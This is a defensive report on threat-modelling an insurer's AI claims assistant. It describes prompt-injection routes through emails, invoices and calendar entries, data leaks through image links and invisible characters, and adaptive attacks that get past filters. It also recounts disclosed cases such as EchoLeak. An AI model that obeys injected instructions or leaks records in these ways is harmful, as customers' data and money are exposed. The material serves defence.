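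The method worked well because each category was a single person. A model that only sorts claims into "approve" and "refuse" would be more likely to reveal what a typical approved claim looks like than the details of any one customer's claim.

Language models can leak exact passages from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied from the training data, including some people's contact details. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes printed training text instead. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees.

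Most of that text came from public web pages, but the insurer's emails are private, so even a few extracted passages could be a serious breach. An attacker would need only ordinary access to the assistant, and each reply would travel over a properly encrypted connection.

Models are more likely to memorise text they see many times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. The insurer should therefore remove repeated emails before fine-tuning, and preferably names and bank details too. Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the weights, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

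Memorisation also undermines deletion. If the insurer destroys the master key to its old claims emails, nobody can read the files, but a model fine-tuned on them may still reproduce some of the text. To be sure the emails are gone, the insurer would also have to delete that model's weights.

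## How is a threat model for an AI system built?

Encryption doesn't stop an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the assistant has to read the invoice to do its job. The insurer needs to know where text from outsiders goes and what actions it can trigger. To find out, a team usually draws how data moves through the system and looks for possible abuse at each step, then decides what to do about the worst of it. This takes the least work before launch, though many teams never do it.

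### Drawing the claims assistant

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, list its four basic elements: external entities (people or systems outside), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Put into words, the insurer's diagram has eight flows:

1. Anyone who knows the address can email the assistant, often with an invoice attached.
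2. The software adds passages from the retrieval store to the model's input.
3. It also looks up the customer's policy and adds the record.
4. The model writes a reply, and the software emails it.
5. The model requests a refund, and the refund function instructs the payment system.
6. The model writes a summary for claims handlers, who read it on an internal web page.
7. The software logs the whole conversation, and the insurer later picks training examples from the log.
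8. From time to time, the supplier sends a new version of the base model.

The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. Flows 1 and 8 cross one because they start outside the company. Flow 2 also crosses one, though it looks internal, because the store includes price lists that vets wrote. So does flow 3, because its policy records contain text that customers typed, such as directions to a farmhouse.

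Teams most easily overlook the boundary after the model. The reply, the refund request and the summary come from the insurer's own machine, but a model that has read a stranger's email may write what the stranger wanted. Flows 4 to 7 therefore deserve as much suspicion as the email.

The main assets in the live system are the customers' records, the money, the claims handlers' logins and the ability to process claims. The insurer can sort attackers by their access, using four classes from Batzolis and colleagues. End users, such as a dishonest customer, have legitimate access. External adversaries have none and work indirectly, for instance by planting text in a document that a customer will forward. Insiders include an employee who can edit the staff guidance, and supply-chain intermediaries include the maintainer of a software library. An open email address makes the first two classes hard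 to separate, because a stranger with no policy can write to the assistant as easily as a customer can.

### What can go wrong with the inputs

In direct prompt injection, the user puts the instructions in their own message. A dishonest customer might claim that head office has approved the refund and tell the assistant to skip the policy check.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that someone other than the user wrote. For example, a fraudster could break into a vet's billing system and add a line of invisible text to every invoice. Honest customers who email those invoices then deliver the attack, and their emails pass any check on the sender.

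*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the dishonest customer and the doctored invoice as one kind of attack. This makes sense for the model, which receives a single string of text either way, but the difference matters when the insurer chooses controls. If the assistant can see only the sender's own records, a dishonest customer can't use it to steal anyone else's data. The same rule does little against the doctored invoice, because the fraudster wants the honest customer's records, which the assistant can still see.

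A poisoned document in the retrieval store reaches every customer whose question retrieves it, until someone removes it. In a threat model for a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate this risk as low if the documents are internal, partly because the company can presumably find out which employee was responsible. They assume that the store holds no product reviews. The insurer can't make the equivalent assumption because its store includes price lists from vets, so an employee should check each list before it is added.

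Flow 7 has a slower version of the same problem, because an undetected fraud is logged as an approved claim and may later become a training example.

### What can go wrong with the outputs

The simplest bad output is another customer's record. For example, a customer might quote a neighbour's policy number and ask how the claim is going. If the assistant's credentials give it access to the whole policy database, the only safeguard is the model refusing to answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that the system itself block access to other users' data for the whole session. When a request arrives by email, the insurer first has to establish who sent it. Sender addresses are easy to forge, so it is safer to send personal details only to the address on file.

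Some leaks are hard to see. An injected instruction might make the model add an image to its reply, with a web address that ends in the customer's bank details. When the customer's mail program loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe attacks that encode data in characters that don't show on screen, so an employee who reviewed the reply could approve it without noticing the leak.

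Other programs can also mishandle the model's text. Claims handlers read the summaries in a browser, which runs any code it finds in a page. If an email gets the model to put code in its summary, and the page inserts the summary unchanged, the code runs with the handler's login and can read whatever the handler can. Web developers routinely prevent this for text that visitors type by converting the characters that mark code into harmless ones before displaying the text. They may forget to do this for the assistant's text because it seems to come from the insurer.

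The third kind of bad output is an unauthorised tool call, such as a request for an undeserved refund. The refund function is the last place to stop such a call, so it should rely on facts the model can't change, such as which account pays the premium.

Checking each tool call separately may not be enough, because, as Batzolis and colleagues warn, an attacker can chain calls that are each permitted. Suppose the insurer later lets the assistant update contact details. An attacker could change the email address on a customer's file, then ask the assistant to send a claim summary to that address. Each request is normal on its own, but together they send the summary to the attacker. The team therefore has to revisit the threat model whenever the assistant gains a tool.

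### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Most useful assistants can read private data, read text from strangers and send something to the outside world. Simon Willison, the programmer behind the rule about lowering a model's privileges, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can write text that instructs the assistant to send out the private data. The claims assistant has all three abilities, in flows 1, 3 and 4. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the attacker deceives the model completely.

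| What the insurer removes | The new design | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant answers general questions from published policy wordings | It can't discuss anyone's claim |
| Untrusted text | Customers enter an amount and a date and pick a treatment from a menu | Staff have to read invoices and explanations |
| The way out | The assistant writes notes for staff, who answer the customer themselves | Customers wait for office hours |

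None of these is very attractive to a company that bought the assistant to answer claims emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a compromise that splits the work between two models, based on an earlier proposal by Willison. At the insurer, it would work like this:

1. A quarantined model reads the email and the invoice. It has no tools and can't see any records.
2. It may return only an amount, a date and one of twelve treatment codes. Ordinary software rejects anything else.
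3. A second model receives those three values. It can look up the policy and propose a refund, but it never sees the email.

A malicious invoice can still make the first model output a false amount. But the fraudster could have just written a false amount on the invoice, so the injection gains them nothing. A drawback of this design is that some explanations, such as one about a dog and a neighbour's chocolate cake, don't fit in a treatment code, so staff have to read those cases.

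The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send data to an attacker could still approve a fraudulent refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the broader principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

### Ranking the threats

The team can now score each abuse from 1 to 3 for both likelihood and harm, then multiply the two scores. Leaking another customer's records scores 3 on both, since anyone can try it by sending an email and one success could expose someone's health details. Fraudulent refunds are just as easy to attempt, but the £100 limit keeps the harm at 2.

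| Flow | What could go wrong | Score | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | A reply contains another customer's records | 9 | The database returns only the verified customer's records | Database manager |
| 5 | An email or invoice triggers undeserved refunds | 6 | The refund function checks the policy and destination account, and enforces a daily total | Payments manager |
| 4 | A reply carries a customer's data to an attacker | 6 | Plain-text replies, only to the address on file, with no outside links or images | Email administrator |
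| 1 | Huge or endless tasks block other claims | 4 | Limits on size, time and number of emails per sender | Operations manager |
| 6 | Code in a summary runs in a handler's browser | 3 | The page displays summaries as text only | Web developer |
| 2 | A planted document changes answers for everyone | 3 | A named editor approves every document | Claims guidance editor |
| 7 | Successful frauds become training examples | 3 | Staff check decisions before anyone trains on them | Model team leader |
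| 8 | A supplier's update changes how claims turn out | 3 | The team verifies the signature and repeats its tests before switching | Model team leader |

The scores are rough judgements, and another team might well swap some of the middle rows. The team also doesn't have to work in order of score. Fixing the handlers' page might take an afternoon, so it makes sense to do that first even though it scores only 3.

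Each owner should be someone who can make the change. The payments manager owns the daily refund total because the AI team can write a limit into the system prompt but can't enforce it in the payment system. None of the controls in the table depends on the model detecting an attack, but the insurer still needs monitoring to detect attacks that happen despite the controls.

### What STRIDE adds, and where it falls short

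The table came from going through the flows one by one, so it contains only what the team happened to think of. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, makes the search more systematic. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, and it sets out which kinds to consider for each kind of element in the diagram:

- **Spoofing:** a stranger forges a customer's email address.
- **Tampering:** an employee rewrites the refund guidance.
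- **Repudiation:** a customer denies having asked for a refund, and the insurer can't prove otherwise.
- **Information disclosure:** a reply includes a neighbour's claim.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of long emails holds up everyone else.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a customer gets the assistant to do something that only staff may do.

The third of these is missing from the insurer's table, so the method has already been useful. However, it is not thorough. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which analysts using STRIDE spent a fair amount of time and still overlooked threats.

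Language models make threat modeling harder still. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) argue in *STRIDE-AI* that traditional methods suit deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. For a conventional refund program, the analyst checks whether a flaw exists. A language model might ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so the analyst also has to estimate how often an attack works.

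Prompt injection fits into STRIDE under tampering or elevation of privilege, but only an analyst who already knows about it is likely to list it. STRIDE also has no category for harm without an attacker, such as when the assistant invents a policy term and a customer relies on it.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapted STRIDE for AI and tried their method on one chatbot in a test environment, where the success rate of attacks fell from 80% to 15%. This shows that the fixes worked against those attacks, but not that another method would have missed the same problems. A 15% success rate is still high when an attacker can keep trying, since ten attempts, if independent, would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

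### Lists of known attacks

An analyst who doesn't know what to look for can start from a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS, which organises attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how). *Towards Secure MLOps* uses ATLAS to match attacks to each phase of building and running a model, with examples from real incidents and from exercises in which security teams attacked their own systems. ATLAS also helps the analyst see an attack as a sequence of steps. For example, an attacker might begin by reading the insurer's technical blog to learn which model it uses, long before sending any email.

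ATLAS doesn't cover every threat. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It reports several that ATLAS lacked, including the leakage of memorised training data. A language model did much of the extraction from the papers, so ATLAS may already list some of these threats under other names.

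The lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, are shorter and easier to use. The 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of incidents, according to OWASP (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven, in order, are supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing power ("unbounded consumption"), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt, flaws in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and improper output handling.

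The insurer's table includes several of these under plainer names. Improper output handling covers the code on the handlers' page, and unbounded consumption covers the endless tasks. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and the refund function is a likely example. Hidden context exposure is new. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover the system prompt, to keep passwords out of it, and never to rely on it alone to enforce a rule. The insurer therefore can't rely on the £100 limit if it exists only in the prompt.

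Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on recorded incidents alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but some attacks may also go unnoticed, because a refund that an attacker talked the assistant into looks much like any other refund in the log. Thieves may also prefer the many databases they can get into without tricking anything. The insurer's likelihood score of 3 therefore reflects how easy the attack is to attempt, since nobody has good figures on how often it happens.

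Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says it is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its first edition, from December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to the next. A newer project, the Agent Control Standard, is meant to help developers enforce limits on running agents.

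Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that each of these resources covers only part of the field. They compare the resources on seven points, including supply chains and systems of several agents. Cisco's own framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other gets more than one. This result is unsurprising because Cisco did the scoring. The criticism is still reasonable, and the insurer would benefit from checking its table against more than one list.

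### A trial on a real email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested how much can be found in practice with AI-specific methods. They studied a small company's system, similar to the claims assistant, that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to produce market reports. The system had 27 data flows. They applied three published methods to it and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of the list's ten categories applied to the system.

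The method based most directly on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection, even though the system reads email from strangers. The other two methods each covered four, including prompt injection. None of the three identified supply chain weaknesses, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks or misinformation. A team at the insurer that relied on any of them could have missed the code on the handlers' page and the refunds.

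This was one system, and the researchers counted a category only when the match was clear, so another team might have found more. But the gaps make sense, because the methods concentrate on what goes into a model, and most of the missing categories concern its outputs or where the model came from.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. One member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. The members said that to use such a method, they would want templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing ticket system. They hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their answers are first impressions.

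### Privacy threats

A system can be secure against attackers and still treat people's data badly. LINDDUN is a method for finding such problems, which it groups into seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Linking applies if an insurer combines a customer's pet claims with their health policy. Detecting means learning that a record exists without reading it, as when the assistant replies that it "can't discuss" a neighbour's claim and so confirms that it exists. Unawareness applies if customers don't know that their emails train the next model.

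STRIDE treats a customer's ability to deny having sent a message as a threat, whereas LINDDUN can treat the inability to deny it as one. A detailed permanent log protects the insurer in a dispute but also preserves everything a customer mentioned in passing, so the insurer has to decide how long it needs the log.

The method predates today's AI systems, and Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriMod4AI* that it omits attacks on the trained model itself. These include model inversion and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used in training. The PriMod4AI tool adds them. It takes a description of each data flow, retrieves the seven most relevant entries from LINDDUN and from a collection of AI privacy attacks, and has a language model list the threats with reasons.

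Savaliya and colleagues tried the tool on a face recognition login and a self-driving car. Two language models agreed on about 78% of the threats for the login and 72% for the car. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because both models worked from the same collections and could repeat the same mistakes. There was also no expert-checked list of correct answers to compare them with. The tool looks useful for producing a first draft that a person then corrects.

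### Stages the diagram leaves out

The insurer's diagram shows the live system. It includes most of the model's earlier history only as flow 8 and leaves out retirement. The 32-stage lifecycle model by Batzolis and colleagues is a useful check for such omissions. It divides the lifecycle by changes in who could attack and how, so it separates 13 activities that other frameworks leave out or merge with others.

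Fine-tuning and alignment, for example, are open to different attacks, though other frameworks often treat them as one stage. Alignment here means training a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. An attacker would tamper with example answers to corrupt fine-tuning and with the judgements to corrupt alignment. In the insurer's case, different companies also carry out the two stages. The insurer fine-tunes the model on its own claims and can inspect those examples, but the supplier did the alignment, which the insurer has to take on trust.

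Batzolis and colleagues also treat signing a model and packaging it as separate stages, and do the same for checking inputs and running the model. They give updates their own stage because updates often install automatically, without the review that the first version received. They also give an agent's permissions their own stage, which no other framework they reviewed does.

Batzolis and colleagues derived the model's stages from earlier frameworks, research and regulations, and have not tested them against incident data. They match three known kinds of attack to stages, but only as illustrations, and plan a separate study to validate the model. Including its operational and governance parts, the model has 53 points to consider, which is a lot for a small team. They suggest starting with the four broad layers (data, model, distribution and application) and adding detail later.

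### Why model an attack that nobody can filter out?

A sceptic might say that recording prompt injection in a threat model is wasted effort if no filter can reliably stop it.

Filters don't reliably stop attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The defences included carefully worded prompts, extra training and separate filters. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero for most of them, but usually in tests that used a fixed set of known attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They tested four filters, and their attacks got past even the most resistant one 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't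 solve the problem.

Unlike a refund fraudster, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. The rates are therefore not a forecast for the insurer. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But human attackers also collectively broke every defence they faced in a competition with more than 500 participants.

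A threat model is useful even when filters fail. Suppose a fraudster sends 300 emails over a weekend, each asking for a £90 refund. If all of them fool the assistant, the insurer loses £27,000. A filter that catches 95% of them cuts the loss to £1,350, but only until the fraudster sends 6,000 emails or finds wording that the filter misses. If the refund function stops at £2,000 a day, the insurer loses at most £4,000 over the weekend, whatever the emails say and however many arrive. Paying refunds only into the account that pays the premium would stop anyone without a policy from receiving one.

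The limit will delay some genuine claims. On the Monday after a storm, genuine claims will use up the £2,000 before lunch, and the rest will wait for staff. Choosing the amount is a business decision, and the threat model gives the payments manager a reason to make it before a fraud happens.

OWASP likewise recommends restricting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply this approach, including the two-model arrangement. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. A customer who asks about a claim gets a link to the claims page, and an injected instruction can at worst make the model pick the wrong action. In another, the model commits to a list of steps before it reads any outside material. An instruction hidden in an invoice then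 can't add a refund to the list, but it can still change the wording of a reply already on the list.

Human approval can fail as a safeguard because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. A claims handler who has just approved 200 genuine refunds is unlikely to study the next one closely, so it makes more sense to require approval only for the few requests that are large or unusual.

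Some risk remains under any of these designs as long as the model writes its own messages to customers. In 2023, users got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar, and screenshots spread widely. The insurer can use fixed wording for any sentence that promises payment and let the model write the rest. The model may still write something embarrassing, such as a remark about a customer's dog. The threat model should list that as an accepted risk and name the manager who accepted it.

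## How often is threat modelling skipped, and what happens then?

Nobody seems to have published a count of organisations that launch AI systems without a threat model. Some surveys cover related questions, such as whether companies check AI tools before using them. Researchers have also been interviewing machine-learning staff since 2020 about what they know of attacks and what they do about them. These studies are small, but their findings agree fairly well on why threat modelling gets skipped. There is much less evidence on whether it prevents incidents.

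### What the early studies found

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, health care and government. All 28 organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for writing safer software. But 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and only five of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on models. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 25 of 28, presumably because it counts the three unclear answers.) One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

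*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) asked 15 practitioners to draw one of their own projects and point out possible threats, which is close to asking for a threat model. The practitioners took ordinary security threats for granted but doubted that anyone had a motive to attack the model.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone get around an AI system. Twenty-four (17.3%) had, but the researchers classed only five of their reports as attacks on machine learning. Two of those five involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. In the most detailed case, employees of a partner company whose job was to label training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the work by stalling or spoiling the labels.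 The other 19 reports described data breaches or ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power, or were too vague to classify.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models. Only one had tested a model for weaknesses an attacker could use, and none monitored a model for attacks.

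One of the 21 participants worked for a company that let clients query its models over the internet. This participant thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to feed a model misleading inputs, but the attacker could send them as queries. On a data flow diagram, this mistake would put the trust boundary in the wrong place. Mink and colleagues recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, and freelancers may get less security training than permanent staff, so their counts are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

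### What has changed since

The clearest sign of improvement is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Of the organisations surveyed, 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This comprised 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once, which misses any later changes.

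The Forum's 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. "A process" could mean anything from a full threat model to a form the supplier fills in, and leaders may not know which one their organisation has. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed.

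Other surveys are less encouraging. Check Point, a security vendor, found that 56% of organisations had no formal process for security-testing their generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. In DSIT's survey, at least 65% of UK businesses using AI reported no security practices for it. The share of organisations without any formal check therefore seems to be between a third and two thirds, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as a check. The share without a threat model is presumably higher, because threat modelling takes more work than most other checks.

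Interviews give a better idea of what developers do. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Each developer diagrammed one risk that their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls against both. Ten developers raised attacks on the tools and data that an agent connects to, which would have been an unusual answer in the earlier studies. However, Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on agent risks.

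Nine of these developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have settled practices or expertise, and one of the nine had found "zero resources available". IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools at the time, so developers at smaller companies probably get less help.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023, so the study is less current than its date suggests. Those with a security education were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine-learning education made no clear difference. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the result fits what Mink and colleagues heard from data scientists who considered security a separate field.

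### Which of the reasons hold up?

Practitioners mostly give four reasons for not dealing with attacks: nobody is responsible for it, they don't have time, they don't have suitable tools, and they don't think attacks really happen.

Unclear ownership has the strongest support, because it comes up in very different groups of people. Some organisations that Kumar and colleagues visited expected their AI provider to handle security. Different interviewees in Mink and colleagues' study assigned the job to the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the company's owner. Data scientists often didn't know how their data had been collected, and an engineer who collected data didn't know what models it was for. At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. One team had to work around a vulnerability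 in a tool because the team that built the tool had other priorities.

This problem affects threat modelling in particular, because an analyst has to trace a stranger's email all the way to the payment system, and at most companies several teams own parts of that route.

Deadlines are a common complaint too. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through the researchers' own networks. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without proper attention to the risks, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. The interviews covered ethics and legal compliance as well as security, so the rush may not have affected security most.

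Time pressure seems to be only part of the problem. Nine developers in Lee and colleagues' study mentioned it, but 22 mentioned the engineering work of adding and maintaining controls, and 12 said that controls made the agent less useful. Teams mostly face these obstacles after they have found a threat, so the obstacles explain why known risks go unfixed better than they explain why nobody looked for them. Still, a team that expects to have no time for fixes has little reason to look.

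The lack of tools was a better excuse for skipping threat modelling in 2020, when Kumar and colleagues were still asking for a shared catalogue of attacks on models. ATLAS and the OWASP lists now fill much of that gap. But *ThreMoLIA* (2025) describes the usual threat-modelling programs as dependent on manual work and security skills, and not adapted to language models. The AI-specific methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried also had gaps. Poor tools can explain why a threat model misses things, but they are a weaker reason for not having one, since the insurer's eight data flows could be drawn on a whiteboard.

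The doubt that attacks happen was partly justified. About half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents rated the chance of an attack on their AI in the next 12 months as low or very low, and few had ever seen one. Some had good reasons, such as that nobody outside the company could reach the training data, while others couldn't imagine why anyone would attack their AI. Respondents who knew that outsiders couldn't reach the data must have worked out who could, which is a small piece of threat modelling.

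Recent evidence on how common attacks on models are is mixed. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response team considers indirect prompt injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. However, it would not have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees monitored their models for attacks, so they would probably have missed the subtler ones. The doubt applies only to attacks on models. A threat model for the claims assistant would also cover stolen keys and open databases, which criminals are known to exploit.

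### Three attacks across a trust boundary

Researchers discovered the flaws in the following cases and demonstrated the attacks themselves. They did not report any victims.

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and follow the instructions. It could then leak confidential text by including it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected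 customers.

In January 2026 the security company AppOmni described a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to manage IT and staff requests (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow lets outside chat services connect to its assistant, which can pass requests on to AI agents. The connection relied on a secret that was the same for every customer, and it accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. A stranger who knew an employee's address could therefore give the agents orders in that employee's name. AppOmni used this to create an administrator account. The agent was carrying out what looked like a legitimate request, so AppOmni didn't need to trick the model. ServiceNow had fixed its hosted systems in October 2025.

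The following month, the security company LayerX reported a problem with extensions for Claude Desktop, which connect Anthropic's model to programs on a person's computer. An attacker could write instructions in a calendar entry, which outsiders can often add by sending an invitation. If the user had installed an extension that can run commands and asked Claude to deal with their calendar, Claude could then run the attacker's commands. Anthropic declined to fix this at the time, saying the problem fell outside its threat model because users decide which extensions to install and what to permit.

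| Case | Line the threat model needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A stranger's email can enter the model's input together with confidential files, and the reply can send data out | Keep outside email away from confidential files, and stop replies from loading outside content |
| ServiceNow | Anyone could be writing through the chat connection, but the agent acts with an employee's rights | A different secret for each customer, a second proof of identity, and fewer rights for agents |
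| Claude Desktop | Text from a calendar can reach an extension that runs commands | Block the combination, or have the user approve each command |

The fixes for EchoLeak and Claude Desktop match Microsoft's general advice on indirect prompt injection, which is to isolate untrusted input and use fixed rules to block the routes data could leave by. One of the IBM developers had applied the same idea to a pair of tools. The agent would never use a sales database together with Google Search if the database held confidential data and the company hadn't approved Google Search to receive it.

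The insurer could easily make the same mistake as ServiceNow. Suppose it lets customers reach the claims assistant through a messaging app and identifies them by the phone number on their account. The team might check the assistant thoroughly and still not ask how the app verifies the number.

### Does threat modelling prevent incidents?

A successful attack shows that the controls failed, but it doesn't show whether anyone had thought about these boundaries. Before EchoLeak, Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from replies and restricted where images could come from, so Microsoft had evidently considered most of the attack route. The attack worked by combining a gap in each defence. In the Claude Desktop case, Anthropic had a threat model, and the disagreement was over what it should include. It isn't publicly known whether ServiceNow's engineers had considered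 a forged identity.

The reverse mistake is to give a threat model too much credit. If the insurer's £2,000 daily limit on refunds stops a fraud, the threat model helped only if the payments manager would not have set the limit without it. Many payments managers would have set one anyway.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without threat modelling and count what went wrong. No published study appears to have done this for AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 for threat-modelling methods that suit generative AI, and narrowed 337 candidates to eight papers. Six tested their method in a case study, one offered a proof of concept, and one studied usability. None of these designs measures whether the method reduces incidents. Because the search was for methods, it could have missed a study of outcomes.

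The closest figures are for ordinary software. Kumar and colleagues cite a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and a 91% fall between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005, after Microsoft introduced its Security Development Lifecycle, which includes threat modelling. But Microsoft had also stopped all new development for two months in 2002 to fix known security bugs, and the later products differed from the earlier ones in many other ways. The figures also count reported flaws, not attacks. They suggest that taking security seriously at every stage can make a company's software much safer, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from threat modelling.

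A simple survey could even give the wrong answer about whether threat modelling prevents attacks. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations whose AI had already been circumvented had more safeguards than the rest, probably because the experience prompted them to act. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have been attacked, and 15 of them then start threat modelling. Of the other 80, 20 already do it. A survey would find past attacks at 15 of the 35 companies with threat models (43%) but at only 5 of the 65 without (8%). Threat modelling would appear to increase the risk of attack, even though all 15 companies started it after they were attacked.

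A large company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of its AI projects get a threat model before launch, then comparing the two groups. But serious incidents are rare, so few companies run enough AI systems to detect a difference reliably. If 5% of systems had a serious incident each year and threat modelling halved that rate, the company would need about 900 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

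Counting the serious flaws that independent testers find just before launch would be more practical. If testers found a serious flaw in 60% of the systems without a threat model and 40% of the systems with one, about 95 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would not be an incident rate, because some of those flaws would never have led to an attack. But a company the size of IBM or Microsoft could probably run such a trial within a year or two, using testers who don't know which systems had a threat model.

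## Why are attacks on AI systems noticed late, and does automated defence help?

No threat model covers everything, so the insurer also needs to notice attacks and malfunctions as they happen. That takes complete records, software that spots trouble in them, a sensible ranking of the alerts, and somebody to act on those alerts. If any of these fails, an attacker can be left free to continue. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's monitoring raised an alert but ranked it too low to wake anyone.

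### What should the insurer record?

An ordinary web server records who requested which page and when. A similar log for the claims assistant would show only that an email came in and a reply went out. To find out why the assistant paid a refund, an investigator needs a record of the text the model received and everything it did next.

| What to log | Example from one claim | Question it helps to answer |
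|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The email, the invoice text and the version of the system prompt | Did the input contain a hidden instruction? |
| Retrieved documents | Three passages, each with a document number and version | Did a planted document change the answer? |
| Model version | The supplier's March release, fine-tuned in April | Did the trouble start with an update? |
| Tool calls | A £90 refund, the checks it passed and the account that received it | What did the assistant do? |
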